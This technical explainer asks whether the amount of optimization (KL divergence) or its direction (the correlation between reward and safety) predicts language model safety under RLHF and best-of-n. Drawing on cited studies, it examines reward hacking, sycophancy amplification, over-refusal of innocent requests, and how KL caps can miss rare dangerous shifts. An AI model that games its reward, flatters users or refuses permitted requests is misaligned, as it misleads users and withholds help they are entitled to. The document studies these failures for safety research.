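# Amount and direction of optimization as predictors of language model safety

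## How language models are optimized, and what the dispute is about

A large language model writes text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations of a prompt and sampling from them. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of this second stage is optimization against a reward, in which a program or another model scores the responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This can make a model safer, but it can also produce one that flatters its users, refuses innocent questions or helps with dangerous ones. Researchers disagree about what predicts the outcome. Some look mainly at the amount of optimization, meaning how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and expect problems to grow with it. Others look at the direction, meaning which responses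 the reward favours, and argue that the same amount of training can make a model safer or less safe.

### Training against a reward

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The base policy, π₀, is the model before the training in question, though it has often already had some instruction training.

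The best-known way to change a policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did it. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two candidate responses at each turn. In the helpfulness sessions they chose the more helpful response. In separate sessions they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so that the developers could train the model away from such behaviour. The first batch contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

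Those comparisons train a preference model, a second language model that reads a prompt with a response and outputs a score r. Training fits the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts the human choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. During reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. No human rates these new responses, which keeps the method affordable. But the policy therefore learns from a prediction of human choice, and it may drift towards responses where the prediction is wrong.

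Constitutional training replaces some of the human choices with written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful. They had it answer harmful prompts, criticize its answers against a principle, and rewrite them, then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. In a second stage, an AI model compared pairs of responses and picked the one that better fitted a principle. They trained a preference model on these harmlessness comparisons and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning as in RLHF. There were roughly ten principles in total. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes AI feedback as a major trend, largely because it costs much less than human feedback, and notes that the designers' preferences still influence training through the principles they choose.

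Best-of-n samples n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's parameters. A larger n means stronger selection. The Anthropic team used best-of-n in the RLHF work to gather better data, mostly with n = 16. The reward can come from a preference model or, for mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the answer or runs the tests.

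### KL divergence and the penalty

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written K here. Sample a response from the trained policy, take the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy, subtract the logarithm of its probability under the base policy, and average over many responses and prompts:

K = average over x, and over y drawn from π, of [ln π(y|x) − ln π₀(y|x)]

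With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. K is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose that a prompt asks for something dangerous and that only two responses exist, a refusal and a compliant answer. The base policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy refuses with probability 0.9. Then

K = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

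Now suppose that training had gone the other way and left a policy that complies with probability 0.9. The sum contains the same two terms in the opposite order, and K is again 0.368. One policy is much safer than the base and the other much more dangerous, at the same K. (K also depends on which policy comes first. Swapping trained and base in the formula gives 0.511, so "KL distance", a common phrase, is loose talk.)

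K limits how much safety can change. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to any label between 0 and 1, such as a judge's verdict that a response is unsafe. The average label can move by at most √(K/2), whether safety improves or worsens. In the example, K = 0.368 gives a limit of 0.43, and the refusal rate moved by 0.40, close to the maximum. The limit holds only for the kind of prompt on which K was measured, so a penalty computed in one prompting context gives no bound for ordinary chat. At K = 2 nats the limit reaches 1, which allows any change.

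Developers often subtract a multiple of K from the reward during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the ordinary reason, which is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The objective becomes

maximize: average reward − K/λ

where λ is the optimization strength. A small λ makes movement expensive and holds the policy near its base; a large λ lets it chase the reward. (The exact solution, the tilted policy, multiplies each base probability by exp(λ × reward) and rescales.) The penalty can be very weak in practice. Bai and colleagues used the equivalent of λ = 1,000 in the RLHF work, and since K typically stayed below 100 nats, the penalty took less than a tenth of a point off the preference-model score. They suspected that they might not need it at all.

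### Proxy reward, gold reward and safety score

People often conflate three quantities when they argue about optimization. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, such as the output of a preference model or an automatic grader. The gold reward is the standard that the proxy is meant to approximate, ideally human judgement. Because human judgement is slow and expensive to collect, experimenters often use a larger reward model instead. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), for instance, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as gold and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. The safety score, g, measures safe behaviour specifically, for example as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses or the share of responses that a judge rates as safe. It may or may not be part of the reward.

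A common form of safety score is the Elo rating, borrowed from chess. Crowdworkers talk to two models at once and pick the better response at each turn, and each model gets a rating fitted to the win rates. A model rated Δ points above another should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) of comparisons, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. A lead of 174 points corresponds to one point of preference-model score. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rise in harmlessness Elo means that people find the new model less harmful than the old one, but it doesn't measure how harmful either model is.

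Gold reward and safety scores can move in opposite directions in ordinary cases. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop a program. A crude safety score that counts refusals would rise, while the gold reward would fall if it tracks what users want. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert attributes such refusals to the balance that developers wrote into their data guidelines, not to RLHF as a method. The reverse can also happen when a model becomes more willing to comply with any request, so that its helpfulness ratings rise while g falls. A decline in gold reward therefore does not by itself show that safety declined.

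Reward misspecification means any mismatch between the proxy reward and what its designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term only when the proxy ranks responses in a different order than the true objective would.

### The scalar view

The case for watching the amount of optimization has four steps.

1. Optimization has an amount, which a single number such as K can express.
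2. Every reward is an imperfect stand-in for what its designers want.
3. More optimization exploits the imperfection more.
4. So safety falls as the amount of optimization grows.

Aouad and colleagues explicitly support the first step in recent work. They describe a "consensus recipe" in which developers fix a divergence budget K in advance and keep the trained policy within it, and they write that K constrains optimization pressure. Their own result is that, in an idealized model, the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to learn the reward, so ten times as much preference data would justify only about 2.3 more nats. The appropriate limit therefore depends on how much data informs the reward, rather than being the same for every model.

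Few people contest the second step for learned rewards. Lambert writes that a reward model can at best correlate with what users want, and he calls overoptimization, where the proxy keeps rising while the gold reward falls, "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF. He states the third step even more bluntly in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course: "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." The survey on reward hacking gives the usual explanation, which is that a high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training, but strong optimization then moves the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable.

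The third step has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimization pressure, which is how *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the literature. True quality can still rise while the gap widens. On the strong reading, true quality falls. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) predicts only that true value "can plateau or decrease" as optimization strength grows. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the result depends on how often the proxy errs by a very large amount. As such errors become more common, optimizing the proxy first becomes useless and then harmful. Step 4 requires the strong reading. It also requires safety in particular to decline, whereas most of this work measures gold reward in general.

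### The direction view

Someone who holds the direction view can accept the first three steps, at least on the weak reading of the third, but deny that the fourth follows when the reward targets safety. If the reward were the safety score itself, a larger budget could never lower the best attainable g, because every policy within the smaller budget also lies within the larger one. Real safety rewards contain errors, so the result depends on whether the gain from the accurate part outweighs the loss from the errors. With the same budget, a reward for complying with dangerous requests should lower g from the start.

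In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) respond to the budget recipe by arguing that maximizing a flawed proxy inside a smaller KL ball is still maximizing a flawed proxy. They call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage without repairing the reward. They instead add a bonus to the reward to guard against its plausible errors. With no KL penalty in the objective, their method's gold reward peaked at 1.43 above its starting value, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The GRPO run also shows that a widening gap between proxy and gold reward does not by itself show that a model has become worse. At that run's best point, the proxy had risen by 2.80, more than twice the gold gain, and the model was still better than when it started.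 The methods they tested reached their best points at 27 to 45 nats, far beyond the 2 nats at which Pinsker's limit becomes uninformative.

But their position only partly fits the direction view. The bonus grows with K because they expect the reward's errors to grow as the policy leaves its base, so they accept the third premise but reject the remedy. Their gold standard is another reward model for general quality, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about safety.

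Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, come closer to stating the view plainly. They write that stronger optimization may amplify misspecification or improve the real target, and that "the direction must be estimated rather than assumed". *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a case in which the reward includes safety. Its safety training aimed to make the policy's safety survive later fine-tuning on other tasks. Policies that moved further from the base during safety training had higher safety reward after the later fine-tuning, which is the opposite of step 4. The comparison covers only values of K below a threshold chosen to preserve helpfulness, so the trend could reverse at higher values.

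A defender of the scalar view will answer that a safety reward, like any other proxy, will fail under enough optimization. That may well be right, and the disagreement is then about where the turning point lies for a given reward and whether real training runs reach it. Some developers already act as if the turning point varies with the reward. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty, and that in his own team's work on terminal agents a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out of the final recipe. He adds that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models are.

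## Whether the amount of optimization is a single quantity

The scalar view assumes that optimization has an amount that one number can express. Researchers use at least seven such numbers: K, its square root, the number of training steps, the n of best-of-n, the optimization strength λ, the proxy reward gained, and the distance that the model's weights have moved. These measures rank models in the same order only in a narrow setting, so outside it, a developer's choice of which one to monitor can matter.

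For a fixed prompt, base policy and reward, several measures of the amount of optimization rise together. Raising λ raises the K of the tilted policy, raising n raises the K of best-of-n, and √K rises whenever K does. On different prompts, however, the same λ can produce very different values of K. In the earlier example, the base policy refuses a dangerous request half the time, and the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a compliant answer. Setting λ = 2.2 lifts the refusal rate to 0.9, at K = 0.368. On a request that the base policy already refuses 99% of the time, the same λ lifts the rate to 99.9%, at K = 0.006. λ also depends on the units of the reward, because doubling every reward and halving λ leaves the policy unchanged. In some training runs λ also varies, because developers often adjust the penalty during training to hold K near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes.

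Researchers use √K because K grows with the square of a small movement, so √K behaves more like an ordinary distance. On a single prompt, √K adds no information to K, but averages of the two over many prompts can rank models differently. Suppose K is 2 nats on half the prompts and 0 on the rest for one model, and 0.9 nats on every prompt for another. The first model has the higher average K (1.0 against 0.9), but the second has the higher average √K (0.95 against 0.71).

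### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale

Drawing n samples and training for some number of steps have no unit in common, so KL is the natural way to compare them. For best-of-n it follows from a formula. Rank the base policy's responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and write u for the fraction of responses that a given one beats. For that response to win, the other n − 1 samples must all rank below it, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that factor over the winning responses is

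K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie and that no single response has much probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is otherwise an upper bound. The bound is loose in the refuse-or-comply example. With a reward for refusing, best-of-16 refuses almost always, and K cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula therefore suits open-ended prompts better than prompts for which a model has only a few distinct answers. The meaning of n also differs between variants of best-of-n. Blockwise best-of-n, which picks the best continuation one piece at a time, generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with an n ten times smaller.

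KL is also only one way to compare two distributions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives best-of-n formulas for others. Swapping the two policies in K gives n − 1 − ln n. The χ² divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). It averages the probability ratio and subtracts one, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm.

| n | K (nats) | K with the policies swapped | χ² |
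|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 992 | 499 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 59,988 | 29,999 |

The rows are in the same order in all three columns, but the spacing between them differs. From n = 16 to n = 60,000, the movement grows by a factor of about 5.5 when measured by KL and about 4,000 when measured by χ².

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. The experiment is four years old and used GPT-3 models, but Aouad and colleagues still follow its basic design. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy using either best-of-n or PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, mostly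 without a KL penalty.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain in gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a higher KL. This is because best-of-n only picks among responses that the base policy would have written, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. On that trend, going from 1.8 nats to 10 takes only 2.3 times as many training steps, whereas best-of-n needs 3,750 times as many samples.

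Proxy reward is a plausible but imperfect measure of the amount of optimization. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, but reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards and then peaked at a higher gold reward. Proxy reward also has no common unit across reward models, so it cannot be used to compare a model trained for helpfulness with one trained for harmlessness.

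Their runs with a KL penalty expose another weakness. At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones, but no measurable advantage in gold reward. The penalized policy had therefore been optimized more as measured by proxy reward, but the same amount as measured by KL, and KL was the better guide to quality here. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, at a point that an unpenalized run would have passed through, so it acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to reduce overoptimization more than an explicit penalty did.

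They nevertheless advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms, and give two counterexamples. The first is a change unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing the proxy or gold reward. Suppose a model begins half its answers with one stock phrase and half with another, and training makes it always use the same one. That adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of KL. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000 sampling does, yet a reader would rate the answers the same.

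The other counterexample is a small, targeted change that greatly alters behaviour. Suppose the base policy answers a certain request with usable weapon instructions once in 10,000 tries, and after training it does so once in 50. The dangerous answer has become 200 times as common, but K is only 0.086 nats, less than a twentieth of the figure for best-of-16.

### Where one number works

Within a single method and a single reward, KL predicted gold reward very well in the same experiments. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n (a curve in √K that rises and then falls) after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The curve then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same proxy, also reached their best gold reward at almost the same K. The larger policy moved less in KL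 over the same number of steps, so a single limit on K would have suited both policies better than a single limit on steps.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* took Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and a Mistral model, gave each the safety training described in the previous section, and then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics problems. The learning rates for fine-tuning varied by a factor of 60. Safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as the KL from the safety-trained model grew. Larger models lost less at the same KL, so KL needs a correction for model size, but the trend is consistent with the scalar view.

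Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make a wider claim for KL that covers different training methods. They studied forgetting, the loss of older abilities when a model learns a new task, in models trained by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In a small image-classification network, forgetting followed a single curve against the KL measured on the new task for both methods, and a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation. The size, sparsity and rank of the weight changes did not track forgetting consistently. They also worked out which set of correct labels would move the network least in KL, and networks trained on those labels by supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning.

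With language models of 3 billion parameters, the fit explained 71% of the variation. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), summarizes the work with the 96% figure, which is for the image network. Other language-model experiments found weaker links. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, or about 27% of the variation explained. It estimated KL from only 100 examples, so noise may partly account for the weaker correlation. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), KL was not associated with accuracy on an earlier task among models trained with GRPO, but higher KL clearly went with lower accuracy among models trained by another method.

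Forgetting is also a special case, since it resembles a loss of safety only when the starting model is already safe and the new training aims at something else, as in the mathematics example. KL then roughly indicates how much of the model's good behaviour is at risk. But a model that still answers most dangerous requests has to move away from its starting behaviour to become safe.

### Distance in the weights

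Developers who can inspect a model's parameters can also measure optimization by the straight-line distance between the old weights and the new. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found a case in which this distance ranks two training methods in the opposite order from KL. They compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that makes many randomly altered copies of a model, scores each copy, and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well. On an arithmetic puzzle task, the two methods reached nearly the same accuracy, 75.1% for evolution strategies and 74.5% for GRPO. Evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far, but its KL on the puzzle prompts was lower, at 0.21 nats against 0.38 for GRPO.

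The KL comparison reverses when KL is measured on a different set of prompts. The team then trained both models on further tasks in sequence. Training on mathematics moved the evolution-strategies model by 0.62 nats on chemistry questions and the GRPO model by 0.01. These values are rough because KL varied considerably between random seeds. Averaged over three seeds, the evolution-strategies model moved 53% as far on the other tasks as on the trained task, and the GRPO model moved 23% as far.

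Hoy and colleagues attribute the large weight distance to a random walk. Most directions in weight space barely affect the task, and the random changes in those directions never cancel out completely. They predict a squared distance of α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate, d the number of parameters, T the number of updates and N the number of copies per update. With α = 0.00075, about 4 billion parameters, 100 updates and 30 copies, the predicted distance is 87. The measured distance was 87.3, so nearly all of it was noise that had little to do with the reward.

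A formula connects the two measures. For a small change u in the weights,

K ≈ ½ uᵀFu

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly each direction in weight space affects the model's outputs on a given set of prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* uses this expansion to point out that a model can travel far at little KL cost in any direction to which F gives little weight. Plain weight distance amounts to replacing F with the identity matrix, so that every direction counts equally.

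That is a poor approximation for safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, examined F for safe responses in two small language models and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. They also cite earlier work in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had little effect. Two updates of equal length can therefore do very different amounts of damage. To account for this, they weight the update by F. The resulting score separated most harmful datasets from benign ones when they fine-tuned all the weights, but not when they used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead.

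F depends on the prompts, so a model's amount of movement differs for each set of prompts used to measure it. The amount of optimization is a single quantity once a developer has fixed the method, the reward and the prompts, but not for a model as a whole.

### What a KL limit guarantees

A developer may want only to cap K, not to compare methods. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees that the average of any score between 0 and 1 changes by at most √(K/2), because it bounds the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies assign to any set of responses. The limit still holds when K is averaged over prompts, because the average of the square roots of several numbers never exceeds the square root of their average.

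The score can move by at most 0.1 at K = 0.02 and by at most 0.5 at K = 0.5, and the limit becomes uninformative at 2 nats. A sharper inequality from Bretagnolle and Huber helps little there, since it still allows a change of 0.93. Best-of-16 has a limit of 0.96 by the formula, and the best reinforcement-learning runs of Wang and colleagues far exceeded 2 nats. For most useful training, therefore, the limit rules out little or nothing.

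Even a tight cap can permit a serious change in a rare behaviour. If a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of dangerous requests, Pinsker's inequality at K = 0.02 allows the rate to reach 11%. The exact limit for a behaviour that either occurs or does not is about 3.6%, which is still more than triple the original rate.

A cap on K also usually applies to an average over many prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous, and training cuts the refusal rate on those prompts from 99% to 1% while leaving all other behaviour unchanged. K is 4.5 nats on the dangerous prompts but only 0.0045 nats on average, so the model appears to have hardly changed. *Robust Policy Optimization* deliberately uses an average limit so that a model can change a lot on the prompts of its new task while staying close to its old behaviour elsewhere. That is reasonable when the new task is mathematics,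 but the limit also allows large changes on other kinds of prompts.

Training logs can make K look small because they often give it per token (a word or piece of a word) rather than per response. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports a run in which a reasoning model was trained for safety with GRPO and the logged KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. Responses averaged between 700 and 800 tokens, so the total was up to about 1.5 nats per response, where Pinsker's limit is 0.87. The logged KL was only approximate, because the software sampled responses from a slightly altered version of the policy.

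The same run had a second mismatch between the conditions in which KL was measured and those in which the model was tested. The model saw a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests only during training, so the KL penalty did not cover the ordinary chat used in testing. There, the unsafe rate was 15.4% before training and 15.3% after, a difference well within the margin of error. The trained model solved 176 of 200 mathematics problems, down from 186, mainly because it more often failed to finish with an answer. This drop was at the edge of statistical significance, and a log of KL on safety prompts could not have revealed it.

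### χ² divergence as an alternative

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes penalizing χ² instead of KL to prevent reward hacking. The two measures can rank the same changes differently, as two earlier examples show. Raising a refusal rate from 0.5 to 0.9 gives K = 0.368 and χ² = 0.64. Raising the rate of a dangerous answer from one in 10,000 to one in 50 gives K = 0.086 and χ² = 3.96. The change in refusals is therefore over four times as large as the change in dangerous answers by KL, but only about a sixth as large by χ².

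This is because χ² uses the probability ratio where KL uses its logarithm. In the training losses in *Correlated Proxies*, a sampled response that has become twice as likely adds 0.19 to the KL penalty and 0.5 to the χ² penalty. A response that has become 200 times as likely adds 4.3 under KL and 198 under χ². Under χ², a policy therefore can't make a formerly rare response common without incurring a large penalty.

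χ² also comes with a better guarantee for rare behaviour. The average of any score can move by at most

√(χ² × variance of the score under the base policy)

In the dangerous-answer example this limit is 0.0199, exactly the change in the rate, whereas Pinsker's limit is 0.21. This limit also applies to scores outside the range 0 to 1, including unbounded proxy rewards, provided their variance is finite. KL gives no such guarantee when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, the case *Catastrophic Goodhart* examines.

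χ² does not repair the other faults of a single number. It has the same value, 0.64, whether the policy moves to 90% refusals or to 90% compliance. It makes the problem of irrelevant changes worse: the ten habits of wording that cost 6.9 nats of KL have a χ² of 1,023. And like KL, it covers only the prompts on which someone measures it.

### Safety prompts and other prompts

Since the choice of prompts matters so much, one might measure K on safety prompts alone and treat any change there as damage. Springer and colleagues formalize this idea. They define a model's skill at, say, refusing dangerous requests as the average log-probability it gives to ideal responses. They assume that the starting model already produces exactly the ideal distribution of responses. Under that assumption, the loss of skill after fine-tuning equals the KL divergence on the skill's own prompts, with the starting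 model first in the formula. They stress that these prompts may differ greatly from the ones used in fine-tuning.

Divergence can also grow at different rates on training prompts and safety prompts. Springer and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the loss of skill early in training grows at least with the fourth power of training time, even when the first updates avoid the sensitive directions. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL on training prompts grew with the square of training time. If both trends held in one run, doubling the training time would multiply divergence by 4 on training prompts and by 16 on safety prompts, so a developer who monitored only the training prompts would notice the problem late.

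Divergence equals damage only under the assumption that the starting model is ideal. Every change to an ideal model makes it worse, so the scalar view is then true by definition. The paper says that weaker local conditions would suffice for its main results. The assumption is a fair simplification for a well-aligned model fine-tuned to do mathematics, but not for a model that still has to learn to refuse.

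In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, to recognize malicious requests and decline them. An AI grader scored each response to a harmful prompt on four points: whether the reasoning assessed the risk, whether the whole response was free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agreed, and whether the refusal offered useful advice. The training also included mathematics, programming and general questions. Whenever a safety update would have reduced the reward on these, the method removed the conflicting part.

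The team then compared the trained model with its base token by token. The KL stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and very low on general prompts. The sustained divergence matters because safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of a refusal, and a single total for K does not show whether the change is concentrated there or spread through the response.

The large movement on safety prompts was an improvement. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the average score on safety tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on mathematics, programming and knowledge tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. A rule that treated divergence on safety prompts as damage would have rejected this model. An overall average of K would have depended mostly on how many safety prompts the developer included. The explicit KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient equivalent to λ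 = 1,000, so the pattern probably came more from the rewards and the mixture of data than from any limit on distance.

Training affected some harmless requests even though KL on general prompts was low. Sun and colleagues also tested innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones, a kind of prompt that falls between the safety set and the general set. The base model wrongly refused 5% of them, while a version trained without such questions refused 48%. When the team added innocent questions to the training data and rewarded the model for recognizing them as harmless and answering them, the rate fell to 22%, and the average on two of the safety tests fell from 99% to 96%.

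## Direction as the correlation between reward and safety

In the refuse-or-comply example, training could end at 90% refusals or 90% compliance with the same K. Predicting the outcome requires a second quantity that relates reward to safety. For a policy that achieves the highest possible reward for its KL, that quantity is the correlation between reward and safety score across the base policy's responses.

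### The tilted policy

On each prompt, the policy that maximizes average reward minus K/λ is the tilted policy:

π_λ(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(λr(x,y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(λr) over the base policy's responses. At λ = 1, if one response scores one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 2.7 times what it was under the base policy. Adding the same constant to every reward on a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies e^(λr) and Z by the same factor.

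Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a short proof that no other policy does better. For any policy π, the objective equals

(ln Z − KL divergence of π from π_λ) / λ

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π is the tilted policy, so the tilted policy is the unique maximizer.

### From the tilt to a formula for safety

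Write E₀ for an average over the base policy's responses to a prompt and E_λ for an average over the tilted policy's. The definition of the tilted policy gives

E_λ[g] = E₀[g e^(λr)] / E₀[e^(λr)]

To see how safety responds to stronger optimization, differentiate with respect to λ. The derivative of the numerator is E₀[g r e^(λr)] and that of the denominator is E₀[r e^(λr)]. The quotient rule then gives

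dE_λ[g]/dλ = E_λ[g r] − E_λ[g] E_λ[r] = Cov_λ(g, r)

The right-hand side is the covariance of safety score and reward under the current policy. It is positive when responses with above-average safety tend to earn above-average reward, and negative when they tend to earn below-average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove this result as a lemma and use it to study sycophancy, where g measures agreement with a user's false belief. The proof holds for any bounded score.

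At λ = 0 the policy is still the base policy, so for small λ the change in safety is about λ × Cov₀(g, r). When each response is simply safe or unsafe, and the base policy is safe with probability p, the covariance has an intuitive form:

Cov₀(g, r) = p(1 − p) × (average reward of safe responses − average reward of unsafe ones)

Safety rises at first if safe responses score higher on average. The size of this effect is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model refuses. This factor is 0.25 for a model that refuses half the time and 0.0099 for one that refuses 99% of the time, so a reward has the most influence on prompts that the base policy refuses about half the time.

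The next step replaces λ with K. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, write the tilted policy's divergence as

K = λ E_λ[r] − ln Z

The derivative of ln Z is E_λ[r], which cancels one of the terms from the product rule and leaves dK/dλ = λ Var_λ(r), where Var is the variance. For small λ the variance stays close to its value under the base policy, so

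K ≈ λ² Var₀(r) / 2

Now write σ_g and σ_r for the standard deviations of safety score and reward under the base policy, and ρ for their correlation, which is the covariance divided by σ_g σ_r. The change in safety is about λ ρ σ_g σ_r, and λσ_r is about √(2K). Together,

change in safety ≈ ρ × σ_g × √(2K)

This combination is derived from the two papers' results, and neither paper states it as a theorem. Because σ_g and √(2K) are never negative, the amount of optimization scales the change, but only the direction, ρ, determines its sign. Near the base policy, the scalar view's conclusion that safety falls as K grows is therefore equivalent to assuming that ρ is negative.

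The largest change the formula can predict is Pinsker's limit, √(K/2), because a score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most one half and ρ is at most 1. A cap on K therefore allows for the worst possible direction and a base policy split evenly between safe and unsafe responses. If the correlation is 0.1 instead, the predicted change is a tenth as large.

### Four responses and three rewards

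Suppose that a prompt has four equally likely responses, two safe and two unsafe. The reward is 1 for some pair of responses and 0 for the other pair, and λ = 1. Each rewarded response has its probability multiplied by e, so the rewarded pair ends up with a total probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.73. That is true whichever pair it is, and K is the same too:

K = 0.731 × ln(0.731/0.5) + 0.269 × ln(0.269/0.5) = 0.111 nats

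| Rewarded pair | ρ | K (nats) | Predicted change in safety | Actual change | Chance of a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 1 | 0.111 | +0.236 | +0.231 | 0.73 |
| Both unsafe | −1 | 0.111 | −0.236 | −0.231 | 0.27 |
| One of each | 0 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The prediction uses σ_g = 0.5, so in the first row it is 0.5 × √0.222 = 0.236. K, λ and the reward gained are identical in the three cases, so none of these measures of amount can be used to distinguish them.

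The approximation worsens as λ grows. At λ = 3, with both safe responses rewarded, K is 0.502 and the formula predicts a rise of 0.501, which would put the chance of a safe response just above 1, but the actual chance is 0.95. The predicted change still has the right sign, but the true curve flattens as safety approaches its maximum.

Best-of-n behaves in much the same way. Drawing two of the four responses and keeping the better one, with ties broken at random, gives a safe response with probability 0.75, 0.25 or 0.50 in the three cases, at K = 0.131 each time. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version for rewards without ties:

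change in g = n × Cov₀(g, u^(n−1))

where u is again the fraction of responses that a given one beats. The reward's ranking has taken the place of its size. Best-of-n therefore makes a model safer when safe responses are common near the top of the ranking, and a larger n gives more weight to the very top.

### Why reward grew with the square root of K

In the RLHF work, Bai and colleagues plotted the preference-model score against √K during training and found roughly straight lines for much of each run. When they used the same preference models to train and evaluate policies of different sizes, the lines were also roughly parallel. The combined formula gives this pattern if the reward itself takes the place of the safety score. A reward has a correlation of 1 with itself, so

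gain in reward ≈ σ_r × √(2K)

For tilted policies, parallel lines would mean that the base models' responses had a similar spread of rewards whatever the size of the model.

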